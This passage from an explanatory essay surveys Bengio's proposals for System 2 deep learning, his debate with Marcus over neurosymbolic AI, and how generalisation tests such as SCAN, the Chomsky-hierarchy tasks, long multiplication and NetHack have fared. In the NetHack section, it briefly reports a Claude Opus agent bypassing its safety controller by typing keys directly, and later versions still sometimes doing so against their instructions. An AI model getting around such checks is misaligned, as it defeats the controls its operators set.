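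In an ordinary network, a unit always gets a given signal from the same place, whereas attention can fetch a value from anywhere. The receiving part may therefore need information about where the value came from, and Bengio's solution was to send the key along with it. The key then works like the name of a variable. Programmers call this indirection, which means referring to a thing by name, whatever its value is.

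Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, explained why names matter for learning. Suppose a network predicts where a ball will land and later sees where it landed. If the prediction was badly wrong, a network that matches things by similarity might not connect the two positions, and so would miss the mistakes it could learn most from. A network that stores the prediction under the key "position of the ball" can still compare them.

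Goyal and Bengio even wrote that attention "implements variable binding", one of the four parts of symbol manipulation that Marcus had listed. But they thought attention still lacked definite types, definite choices of one element over another, and better machinery for deciding which pieces of knowledge to combine. GPT-2 already used this kind of attention, so binding in this loose sense had not been enough to prevent the mistakes Marcus collected.

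### The consciousness prior

To justify relying on the few elements that attention selects, Bengio made an assumption about the world that he called the consciousness prior. He took it from global workspace theory. In that theory, the brain does most of its work unconsciously, and only a handful of items at a time reach a shared workspace where the rest of the brain can use them. He used "conscious" to mean only what people can report in words, and set aside the question of subjective experience. In his proposed network, attention would select the contents of a tiny conscious state from a very large unconscious one.

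Bengio's example was the sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground", which mentions very few things but is a strong prediction that is almost always right. It is very hard to find a rule that reliably predicts one pixel from three others. Bengio inferred that the concepts people have words for are unusual in allowing strong predictions from so few variables, and that a network might discover such concepts if it were designed to search for variables that allow this.

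In a 2019 revision of the paper, Bengio expressed the idea mathematically as a sparse factor graph. Let *S* be the set of all the high-level variables, such as whether someone drops the ball and where it ends up. The prior is that the joint probability of all their values has the form:

*P*(*S*) = (1/*Z*) ∏ⱼ *f*ⱼ(*S*ⱼ)

Each factor *f*ⱼ is a function of a subset *S*ⱼ of the variables, and gives a high number when their values fit together and a low one when they don't. A factor for the ball would give a very low number to "dropped, and still in mid-air a minute later". The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. "Sparse" means that every subset is small, which greatly reduces how much there is to learn. For twenty yes-or-no variables, a table of every combination has 1,048,576 entries, while thirty factors with three variables each would have only 240 in total.

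The variables can depend on one another. For example, a factor can record that "knife" and "fork" go together. Goyal and Bengio also wanted the factors to be reusable. "If John is hungry, he looks for food" is about one person, while "if *X* is a human and *X* is hungry, *X* looks for food" applies to anyone. The early hybrid KBANN could not express general rules like the second one, which Marcus thought neural networks needed most.

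The 2017 paper was a proposal without experiments, and it left unsolved a basic difficulty in training the attention mechanism. The obvious method is to reward the mechanism for picking variables that predict each other well, but Bengio pointed out that the network would then always choose something trivially predictable, which would be no use for understanding the world. Other researchers built on the idea. In *Neural Consciousness Flow* (2019), for instance, a "thought" consists of a few selected nodes in a graph and the links between them.

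### Learning from changes

Bengio also hypothesized that most changes in a situation start with an intervention on one or a few causes, because actions happen at a particular place and time. People can often explain a change in a single sentence, such as "someone locked the door", even if it affects everything they do next. If he was right, a network that represents the world in the right pieces would have to relearn only one or two of them after a change.

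Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, used this hypothesis to tell causes from effects. Rain causes people to open umbrellas, and opening umbrellas does not cause rain. A network that sees only how often the two occur together cannot tell which is which, because the same data fit both of these descriptions equally well:

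*P*(rain, umbrellas) = *P*(rain) × *P*(umbrellas | rain)

*P*(rain, umbrellas) = *P*(umbrellas) × *P*(rain | umbrellas)

When the weather gets wetter, only *P*(rain) changes in the first description, since people respond to rain as they did before, while both parts of the second change. If each variable has *N* possible values, the first model has to relearn *N* − 1 numbers and the second *N*² − 1. In the experiments *N* was 10, so the correct model had 9 numbers to relearn and the wrong one 99.

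The correct model did adapt faster in simulations, which the researchers repeated 10,000 times. The gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples after the change and eventually disappeared, so a large amount of new data would have hidden the causal direction. They turned the speed of adaptation into a training signal, an approach known as meta-learning, or learning to learn. The system starts with a number γ, from which it computes σ(γ), its estimate of the probability that A causes B. It then adjusts γ to reduce:

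*R* = −log[σ(γ) *L*(A→B) + (1 − σ(γ)) *L*(B→A)]

Each *L* is the likelihood that one of the two models assigned to the new data while the model was adapting. The model that adapts faster gets a higher likelihood, so reducing *R* shifts the estimate towards that model.

This fits Pearl's argument that a machine cannot learn about interventions from passive data alone, because the data here include the effects of an intervention, although nobody tells the learner what the intervention was. But the advantage depends heavily on what changes. If people's response to rain had changed instead of the weather, the correct model would have had to relearn 90 numbers rather than 9, while the wrong one would have had to relearn 99. The data were also artificial and involved only two variables. Bengio and colleagues wrote that much more work was needed to evaluate the approach in other settings.

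### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, put several of these ideas into a working network. They started from the LSTM, the type of network for sequences that Hochreiter co-invented, which updates its whole internal state at every step. They replaced it with several small modules, each with its own state and weights. At each step:

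1. Every module uses attention to compare its query with the current input and with a blank alternative.
2. The modules that give the least weight to the blank become active, for example four out of six.
3. Each active module updates its own state, while the others stay as they were.
4. The active modules then use attention to fetch information from all the modules, including the inactive ones.

Researchers hoped that different modules would come to handle different parts of the world, such as separate balls that move independently and interact only when they collide. They did not assign these specialisms to the modules in advance.

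In one test, networks had to reproduce a short sequence of characters after a long run of blanks. Training used 50 blanks. With 200 blanks, the modular network still had an error of 0.00, compared with 0.54 for a transformer and at least 3.56 for an LSTM.

A second test used handwritten digits, which the networks received one pixel at a time. The networks trained on small pictures and then had to recognise larger ones. These are their accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs:

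| Network | 16 × 16 pixels | 19 × 19 pixels | 24 × 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, 4 of 6 modules active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Modular, 5 of 6 active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| Modular, all 6 active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM (larger version) | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

The best version of the modular network clearly beat the others on larger pictures, though it still got most of the largest ones wrong. The network did worse with five active modules than with six, and with five it also did worse than the LSTM at 19 × 19 pixels. If the gains came from selecting modules, as the theory suggests, five should have done better than six.

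The modular network also did better in the remaining tests. After training on four bouncing balls, it predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM, and doubling the LSTM's size hardly changed the gap. In a simulated world where the task was to fetch an object, the modular network handled distracting objects that were absent from its training better than the LSTM did, though not perfectly. Replacing the LSTM with modules in a game-playing system also improved its results on Atari games. When the researchers gave every module the input in the Atari tests, performance fell substantially but stayed above the LSTM's, so selecting which modules received the input explained only part of the improvement.

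These experiments are good evidence that a prior can help a small network on a suitable task. They provide little evidence about large networks, and Goyal and colleagues wrote that their goal was "not to outperform highly optimized baselines". A 2021 follow-up, *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, added meta-learning to the modules. The same year, Bengio told a conference that his group was trying to merge its modular networks with its work on causality, according to AIhub's *#IJCAI2021 invited talks round-up 2* (2021). The group wanted a network that would build a causal explanation as it went along, from items in its memory.

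### What Bengio wanted from classical AI

One slide in the 2019 lecture comes close to answering whether System 2 deep learning called for symbols. Bengio wanted three things that symbolic AI had always offered: systematic generalisation, knowledge in small exchangeable pieces, and the ability to manipulate "variables, instances, references & indirection". On the same slide he listed what he thought symbolic AI lacked:

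- It could not learn efficiently from large amounts of data, so people had to write the rules.
- Its symbols had no connection to perception. Bengio wanted the meaning of "ball" to rest on what balls look like and how they behave.
- A symbol such as "cat" is an arbitrary code, with nothing in common with "dog". In a neural network the lists of numbers for the two overlap, so some of what it learns about cats carries over to dogs.
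- It searched through possibilities without having learned where to look. Bengio wanted trained intuition to guide the search, as it does when a Go player sees at once that a move is good.
- It handled uncertainty badly.

He also doubted that adding symbolic logic to a neural network would solve these problems. In the 2019 version of *The Consciousness Prior* he wrote that "pasting symbolic logic computations on top of a deep learning encoder might not succeed", because the logic would lose the network's ability to deal with uncertainty and context. In the 2017 version he said more bluntly that he was not proposing a return to symbolic forms of knowledge.

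Bengio wanted neural networks to do most of what symbols do, but not in the usual way. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms, his networks fall somewhere between implementing symbol manipulation and replacing it. They bind variables and apply general rules, but the bindings are weighted mixtures and the rules are learned and approximate. The builders of the CLEVR system, which Marcus cited as a successful hybrid, wrote its thirteen operations by hand, whereas Bengio would have wanted the network to learn them.

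### Priors or more data

Bengio's case against relying on scale was less absolute than it sounded in his lecture. In a version of their paper revised in or after 2022, Goyal and Bengio wrote that larger datasets and more computing power were "important but insufficient" without additional priors. But they also described priors as "training data in disguise", meaning that a network without the right prior can compensate with more data, though possibly exponentially more. They expected the advantage of even a good prior to shrink on very large datasets, and in their conclusion they named scaling as one way to close the gap with human thought.

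These statements are hard to reconcile fully. If more data can replace a prior, the prior saves data but isn't necessary, at least for cases the data cover. Goyal and Bengio's best reply is that some situations, like those in a science-fiction story, are so new that no amount of data from the old distribution contains them. It is less clear whether this applies to a model trained on much of the internet, which includes a great deal of science fiction.

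They also defined a prior broadly, including how a network is trained as well as its design, and counted attention itself as a prior. Almost any improvement other than more data, parameters or computation could therefore qualify as the missing ingredient, so their prediction is easier to fulfil than Marcus's claim that AI would need symbol manipulation.

### The debate with Marcus

Marcus and Bengio debated for two hours at Mila on 23 December 2019, twelve days after the lecture. Marcus had spent a year arguing with deep-learning researchers on Twitter, but the debate was "remarkably civil", according to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, a newsletter article. Smith (2020) reported in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* that they found common ground on building hybrid systems. They differed mainly over terminology and the history of the methods.

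Marcus and Bengio kept arguing in writing, and the debate's web page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*, lists five replies from the next nine days. Marcus published a "post mortem" subtitled "The Deep Learning Pivot" on 26 December, and Bengio answered the same day. On 27 December Marcus replied with "A research program is not a set of techniques", and Bengio offered a definition of deep learning. Marcus wrote again on 1 January about "terminology". Judging by the titles, the argument had become largely about what deep learning was.

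The definition of deep learning mattered because it determined who could claim the new ideas. Marcus had already claimed in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* that Bengio was "pretty much saying the same thing" as Marcus had six years earlier. After the debate, Marcus pointed out that Bengio now talked about passing variables by name, a standard technique of symbol manipulation. If deep learning is the attempt to do without symbols, this was a change of direction. But in March 2020 Marcus told MIT Technology Review that Bengio had described deep learning's only commitment as being "neurologically based". Under that definition, a network that passes variables by name is an improved neural network and still counts as deep learning.

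Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020) reported that, a year after the debate, Marcus described its question as whether big data and deep learning alone were enough for AGI. The two men agreed that giving more data to 2019 designs would not be enough. Whether they thought deep learning would be enough depended on what the term covered.

Marcus and Bengio disagreed about what to build, not only about words. In February 2020 Marcus wrote of Bengio's work on causes and modules that "stronger medicine may be needed". He wanted AI systems to draw on explicit stores of knowledge and on symbolic machinery that already worked, whereas Bengio wanted networks to learn both. Experiments could in principle settle this, since a network that reasoned reliably with no hand-written operations would support Bengio's view, and repeated failure to train one would support Marcus's.

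### What became of the proposals

Attention is the only one of Bengio's proposals that is clearly central to today's leading models. He was right to call it a key ingredient, but this hardly counts as a successful prediction, because transformers had used attention since 2017, before he gave the lecture. The more symbol-like additions that he and Goyal thought attention needed, such as definite types and definite choices, have not become standard.

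Many large language models, including several from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also activate only some of their modules at a time. They use a "mixture of experts", in which a small learned component sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. But Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced a large-scale version of this in 2017, before Bengio's group published its modules. Its main purpose is to save computation. Unlike the group's modules, the sub-networks do not keep their own running state, and their designers do not expect each one to track a separate object.

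The sparse factor graph and the training signal based on causal changes have had much less influence. Neither appears in the published designs of leading language models, although companies no longer publish all the details. Yet those models gained some of the fast adaptation that Bengio wanted from meta-learning. GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which OpenAI described as a kind of meta-learning. It learned to do this by predicting text, without being rewarded for adapting quickly. This counts against the view that such abilities required a special prior. But the models needed far more text than any person reads in a lifetime, so Bengio's complaint about the number of examples still applies.

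Bengio did not change his mind when language models first became fluent. About a year after his group began work on a new method called generative flow networks, he repeated in an essay, *Yoshua Bengio*, that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap". He complained that text generators only learned to predict the next word and did not build an internal structure for the concepts they used. His new networks would build such a structure explicitly, as a graph of concepts, adding one concept or link at a time.

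### Are reasoning models what he asked for?

Since 2024 the leading AI companies have trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. From the outside, this process looks very much like System 2. Bengio's slide described System 2 as slow, logical, sequential and linguistic, and he had written that reasoning basically consists of combining conscious states one after another. The written steps also act as the kind of bottleneck he wanted. The network does an enormous amount of calculation for each word but adds only that word to the text available to it and any reader.

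Reasoning models resemble Bengio's proposal less in their internal design. Bengio believed that a thought could be turned into a sentence but was "not the sentence itself", because it also contains relations and uncertainty that words leave out. He wanted a network to have separate pieces of causal knowledge that it could recombine, and a small workspace holding only a few items. A typical reasoning model is a transformer that can attend to thousands of its earlier words at once, and its developers do not build in a causal graph. It became a reasoning model mostly through further training, usually by reinforcement learning.

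Someone who takes Goyal and Bengio's broad definition of priors literally could still credit them with the result. They counted training methods as priors, and they considered the link between high-level concepts and words perhaps the most influential prior on their list. Training a network to reason in words uses that link directly. On this reading, Bengio was right that deep learning needed something besides scale and that it could come from inside the field. He was mostly wrong about the particular designs, and reasoning models needed to borrow even less from classical AI than he had expected.

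## Why were neural networks expected to need symbols, and how have the tests aged?

Most of the predictions rested on one argument about how neural networks generalise. Critics backed it with tests that other researchers could repeat on later systems, and the results have supported some parts of the argument more than others.

### The argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Thought depends on rules that hold for every instance of a kind, including instances the thinker has never met.
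2. Neural networks interpolate. They do well on cases that lie among their training examples and badly on cases outside them.
3. Networks therefore won't learn such rules from examples, and their builders have to supply the rules.

Most of the evidence for the premise about thought comes from people. Someone who learns the word "sister" can apply it to any family. In a 1999 experiment, Marcus and his colleagues found that seven-month-old infants could learn the pattern in made-up phrases such as "la ta ta" and recognise it in new phrases that shared none of the syllables.

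Marcus pictured the training examples as a cloud of points, with networks reliable when interpolating inside the cloud and unreliable when extrapolating outside it. One system for learning mathematics could correctly add as many as six ones but went wrong with seven or more. Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, called networks' failure at extrapolation "absolute". Marcus was more careful, noting that success or failure depends heavily on the problem's setup, including the representation of the inputs.

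The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because even if ordinary training does not produce general rules, a different kind of training might, or a different design without explicit symbols. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, a 2022 essay for the magazine Noema, Marcus agreed that symbol manipulation might be learnable and wrote that nobody had ever denied this. He insisted only that something has to be built in, either symbol manipulation itself or an undiscovered mechanism that lets a system acquire it. That position is easier to defend but much less informative, since every learning system has something built in.

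### Copying binary numbers

Marcus's simplest example, which he first published in 1998, is a network that learns to copy four-digit binary numbers. It has one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with a hidden layer in between. Its training examples are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, which are all even and so all end in 0. Marcus gave these typical results for new numbers:

| New input | A person's answer | The network's answer |
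|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The network copies new even numbers but turns odd numbers into even ones. The reason lies in how training changes the weights, and it is easiest to follow without the hidden layer. The last output unit then computes:

*y*₄ = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *b*)

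Here *x*₁ to *x*₄ are the input digits, *b* is a constant that the network also learns, and σ squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1. After each example, training changes each weight by:

Δ*w*ⱼ = η(*t* − *y*₄)*x*ⱼ

In this formula *t* is the correct last digit and η is a small positive number. Since *t* is always 0, the bracket is always negative, so training can only lower *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and *b*. It never changes *w*₄, because *x*₄ is always 0. Suppose training ends with the first three weights at −2, *b* at −3, and *w*₄ still at its random starting value of 0.1. For 1111 the total is −8.9 and the output is about 0.0001, which counts as 0.

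Adding a hidden layer changes little. The weights leading out of the last input unit still never change, and the last output unit still never gets an example where the answer is 1. Marcus found that adding more hidden layers, or more units to each layer, made no difference. The other three output units learn to copy, but this doesn't help the last one, which has its own weights and error.

Now suppose the designer makes all four positions share the same two numbers:

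*y*ᵢ = σ(*wx*ᵢ + *b*)

The first three positions contain both 0s and 1s, so training can find values that work, such as *w* = 10 and *b* = −5. These turn a 1 into 0.993 and a 0 into 0.007. Because the last position uses the same values, the network now copies 1111 correctly, although no training example ended in 1.

The designer supplied the assumption that every position works the same way here, not a rule for copying. Convolution builds a similar assumption into vision networks, as Marcus often pointed out, and transformers apply the same weights to every word in a text. The assumption could have been wrong. The four training examples fit the rule "copy the first three digits and write 0" just as well as they fit the human answer, "copy all four", so the first network did not make a logical error.

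The example therefore supports the premise about interpolation for only one kind of network. More scale did not fix the problem, but a built-in prior did. Marcus could reasonably claim some credit for this, since applying one formula to any digit is close to an operation over a variable.

### SCAN and the word "jump"

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested neural networks on a task closer to language. They wrote a small grammar, SCAN, that generates 20,910 commands from 13 words. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times.

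They trained 180 versions of the recurrent networks then common in machine translation, each time holding back different commands for the test:

| Commands held back for the test | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Every combination that includes "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every combination that includes "jump" | 1.2% |

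In the last two tests, the training data repeated the basic command on its own many times and included every combination of the other verbs. Someone who knows "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" can work out "jump twice". The networks could not. They managed "turn left" because the same action also appears in other commands, such as "walk left". Even their successes were odd, since one network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

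Marcus saw the results as confirming his 2001 conjecture about an earlier kind of recurrent network. Lake and Baroni agreed that the networks failed to extract systematic rules, but did not conclude that someone had to write the rules in. The possible remedies they listed included extra memory, ready-made functions for individual words, and training a network on many related tasks so that it learned how to learn.

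They also admitted that the "jump" test might be unfair, because nothing in the training data indicated that "jump" was the same sort of word as "walk". When they added eight combinations with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

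Other researchers tried new designs. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a substantial improvement from a network that processes the arrangement of words separately from their meanings, a built-in prior of the kind the critics recommended.

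The remedy that worked best on "jump" changed the network's training but almost nothing about its design. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer "without added symbolic machinery" on many short episodes, with words changing meaning from one episode to the next. In each episode, the network gets a few examples of how the words work and then has to carry out a new command. In ordinary training "jump" always means the same thing, so a network can memorise it. Memorising doesn't work when meanings change, so the network has to learn how to infer a word's meaning from an example and combine it with others.

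The transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong with ordinary training and 0.22% wrong with the new training. This result bears most directly on the argument's conclusion, because nobody gave the network a rule or a place to store one. Lake and Baroni did use hand-written grammars to generate the examples, as a defender of hybrids could point out, but the finished network ran without them.

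The same study also tested the premise about thought. Lake and Baroni taught 25 people a few invented words and asked them to interpret new combinations. Their answers exactly followed the rules 80.7% of the time. About a quarter of the errors came from treating every word as the name of a single object, even words that meant something like "three times". People seem to use general rules, but less dependably than the premise implies.

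The new training did not help with length. The error rate was 100% on SCAN commands that needed longer sequences than any in training. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, but won't by itself let a network generalize beyond them. This is the same premise about interpolation, applied to whole episodes instead of single examples.

Large language models passed the length test by writing out steps. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google prompted a relative of GPT-3 to break each command into shorter ones and translate them in turn. With 14 worked examples in the prompt, the model scored at least 99% on every version of SCAN, including the one with longer sequences.

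### The Chomsky hierarchy

The largest test of interpolation came from DeepMind. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with strings of symbols. The training strings had up to 40 symbols, and the test strings had 41 to 500. The difference in length would not affect a network that had learned the right procedure.

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks such tasks by the memory that the simplest machine for the job would need:

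- A regular task needs only a fixed amount of memory, however long the string. Checking whether a string has an even number of 1s is regular, because the machine only has to remember "even so far" or "odd so far".
- A context-free task needs a stack, which works like a pile of plates where only the top one is within reach. A machine can reverse a string by piling up the symbols and then taking them off again.
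- A context-sensitive task needs a tape on which the machine can go back to any entry, as it must in order to write out a string twice.

The researchers tested three standard designs and two that they had given extra memory. These are some of the scores, in per cent of symbols correct. Each is the best of ten runs, and guessing would score 50:

| Task | Recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer | Recurrent with stack | Recurrent with tape |
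|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of 1s | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Add two binary numbers | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Multiply two binary numbers | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |

The transformer did little better than guessing on most of these tasks. Delétang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the labels that tell a transformer where each symbol stands in the string. Beyond position 40, these labels take on values that never occurred in training, and the network's internal activity then looks completely different. More training data did not help, which the researchers thought "might imply hard limits for scaling laws". Within weeks, Marcus cited the study as evidence that current networks neither had symbol manipulation built in nor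 could reliably learn it.

For these networks, the study strongly supports the premise about interpolation, but what it implies about the conclusion is less clear. The successful designs had a built-in memory with operations from classical computer science, such as "push" and "pop", and no other remedy in this debate looks so much like the one Marcus wanted. But nobody programmed the networks to use the memory correctly. When Delétang and colleagues looked inside one that could reverse strings, they found that it had learned to push every symbol onto the stack until the string ended and then pop them off. Even the network with a tape ran out of steps on multiplication, which takes more steps than there are symbols in the string.

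The standard networks were also at a disadvantage because, in the main experiments, they could not read their own output and so had nowhere to write down intermediate results. A language model can use the text it has written as a kind of tape.

Length still causes errors, though fewer than before. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) describes a test in which leading models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, added pairs of numbers. Accuracy dropped as the numbers got longer, and most models made some errors with 20-digit numbers. The one exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which usually did the sum with a short Python script.

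### Multiplying long numbers

Marcus also pointed out in 2022 that Minerva, Google's new language model for mathematics, "still struggles with multiplying 4-digit numbers". Schoolchildren can learn a method that works for numbers of any length, but Minerva apparently had not learned one from training data that included billions of words and symbols.

Multiplication is harder than it looks because the digits of the answer depend on one another. Call the digits of the two numbers *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ, counting from the right and starting at 0. Then digit *k* of the answer, *c*ₖ, and the amount carried to the next column, *r*ₖ, are:

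*s*ₖ = the sum of all products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*

*c*ₖ = (*s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁) mod 10

*r*ₖ = (*s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁) ÷ 10, rounded down

For 12 × 34, the right-hand column is 2 × 4 = 8. The next is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and carries 1. The last is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which makes 4, so the answer is 408. With two four-digit numbers, a middle column is the sum of as many as four products and a carry that may depend on every column to its right.

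In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a small transformer on four-digit multiplication problems and their answers. It got fewer than 1% completely right. It learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the middle ones, and a network with six times as many layers did no better.

Bai and colleagues got the same small network to score 100% by training it differently. They first included the full working with every problem, then deleted eight more symbols from the beginning of the working at each stage of training, until only the problem and the answer were left. The network learned to do the missing steps internally. They trained another version without any working, but also taught it to predict the running total for each column, and it scored 99%. They concluded that the network's design could represent multiplication, but that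 ordinary training got stuck on a partial solution that ignored the links between distant digits.

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (October 2026), Satariyan, Cousin and Biau made an even smaller change by putting spaces between the digits, so that 0456 became 0 4 5 6. Accuracy on four-digit problems rose from 1% to 89%, with no written working. Two further runs with spaces reached 80% and 78%. Their best guess is that each space gives the network a spare position to work out the next digit, whereas without spaces the same position has to represent one digit and predict another. They have not yet tested this explanation, and they trained the version without spaces only once. Most of the remaining errors were off by exactly one, as expected if the network sometimes gets the carry slightly wrong.

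These results count against the conclusion that builders have to supply rules, and they support Marcus's remark that much depends on how the inputs are represented. They also resemble the copying example. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that transformers learn each digit of a product semi-independently, much as Marcus's network learned each output unit separately. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes transformers that learned long products from both ends at once, rather than in the order a person would carry. Ordinary training rewards each digit as soon as it is right, even if the network has not found a method that produces all of them.

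*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most large commercial models now get more than 90% of three-digit multiplication problems right without any written working, but even the leading models still fail at five digits. Scale, along with whatever else changed between models, has therefore helped a little.

Writing out the steps has helped far more. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with no limit on reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 20.6% to 42.2%, so the benefit depends a good deal on the model. Yuntian Deng, one of Bai's co-authors, said in AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024) that GPT-4o already had trouble with four-digit numbers, while o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, could handle up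 to nine digits.

An informal online check shows how accuracy fell with length in 2025. *Are LLMs any good at mental math* gives these averages for a wide range of models, many of them small or old:

| Digits in the two numbers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 96% |
| 3 and 3 | 86% |
| 4 and 4 | 66% |
| 5 and 4 | 58% |
| 6 and 6 | 24% |
| 7 and 7 | 10% |
| 9 and 9 | 0% |

The 0% is doubtful, because the program that marked the answers had rounded the correct result of the nine-digit problem. An update from June 2026, *LLM Mental Math*, fixed this. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 then got all 35 of their answers right, including those to the nine-digit problem. The test had only seven different problems, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the trend. Minerva's difficulty with four digits is no longer a good guide to what language models can do.

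Writing out steps helps only if the model can do each one. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) shows a very small model attempting 983 × 43. The model got all six partial products right, from 36,000 down to 9, but it then had to add them in a single step and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

Reasoning models may also have learned something narrower than the general method. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) covers multiplication in unfamiliar number systems, such as base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6 and "10" means seven. The method is the same as in ordinary arithmetic; only the times tables change. A reasoning model with seven billion parameters solved none of the four-digit problems in base 7 at the first attempt, and only 26% within 32 attempts. The model was small, and many people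 would struggle too, but a program that applied the method to variables would need only a different value for the base. The result is therefore some of the better recent evidence that networks interpolate.

### NetHack

The 2021 NetHack competition was a less direct test of the argument, since playing a long, complicated game takes much more than learning one rule. Marcus suspected in Nautilus that the ever-changing dungeons favoured the symbolic program, because networks "frequently stumble when confronted with novelty".

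The organisers gave different reasons in *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022). Programmers found it easy to turn what they knew about the game into strategies, such as looking for a particular town, but nobody knew a good way to give the same knowledge to a network that learned by trial and error. Rewards were also rare, and the network had difficulty learning which of thousands of earlier moves had earned them. These reasons concern missing knowledge and slow learning more than extrapolation.

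The result also gives little support to hybrids. The best entry in the neural category, by a team called RAPH, was a hybrid. Hand-written rules decided when to eat, explore or fight, and a trained network handled only the fighting. The margin of about 3 to 1 that Marcus cited was over this hybrid, and the three best entries overall contained no neural network. None of them played well by human standards. The winner's median score of 5,300 was only just above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score, while people who finish the game average 6.98 million.

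Researchers now use NetHack mostly to test language models, often with a different measure. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) explains that the game's own score does not always reflect progress towards winning. *PRO-LONG* (2026) instead uses BALROG progression, which scores a program by the deepest level and the most experience it reaches, based on how often people who got that far went on to win. These results cannot be compared directly with the scores from 2021.

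Some recent results do use the old score. *Agent Plasticity* (2026), a study of whether AI agents improve with experience, includes two games by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An early version of the agent scored 576 and a later one scored 25,822. The second score is almost five times the 2021 winner's median, but it comes from a single game. The 2021 winner scored more than 30,000 in one game out of 20 when it played the Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, so the two Opus games can't show which program is better on average.

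They do show that the early and later versions differed partly in their use of a tool. In NetHack, praying heals a character who is in serious trouble and has not prayed recently, but at other times it can be fatal. The agent plays through a controller, an ordinary program in its tools folder that refuses risky prayers. The early version bypassed the controller by typing keys directly, prayed, and died. Afterwards, the agent's instructions included a rule to pray only through the controller. In the later game, the agent waited until the controller allowed a prayer and recovered fully.

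The winning program of 2021 had a similar rule. As a last resort, it prayed when its character was fainting from hunger, but never within 500 turns of the previous prayer. The program could not bypass this rule, whereas later versions of the Opus agent still sometimes bypass the check and die while praying.

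## What would make the prediction right or wrong?

The prediction is that AI can't reach some goal without a neurosymbolic hybrid, so one clear case of a non-hybrid system reaching that goal would refute it. A hybrid system reaching the goal would be much weaker evidence for the prediction, because the hybrid design may have contributed nothing.

A part can be common to nearly every working system without being necessary. In 1930 practically every powered aeroplane had a propeller, yet jet aircraft flew without them from 1939. A better test of whether a part is necessary is to remove it and see whether the system fails, which AI researchers call an ablation. But an ablation shows only that a particular design depends on the part. The aeroplanes of 1930 would have stayed on the ground without their propellers, even though other designs could fly without them.

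The prediction would be wrong if someone achieved the progress in question without a hybrid, but people can only settle that if they agree on what counts as a hybrid and what counts as that progress. A hybrid that fails doesn't count against the prediction. Marcus had written that hybrids were necessary but not sufficient, and *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) repeated that they were not enough on their own. The poor score of the best NetHack hybrid in 2021 is therefore not evidence against the prediction.

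### What counts as a hybrid

Scientific American called the definition of neurosymbolic AI "blurry", and quoted Marcus's description of the field as "a very large universe". In his 2020 lecture, Kautz divided it into six types:

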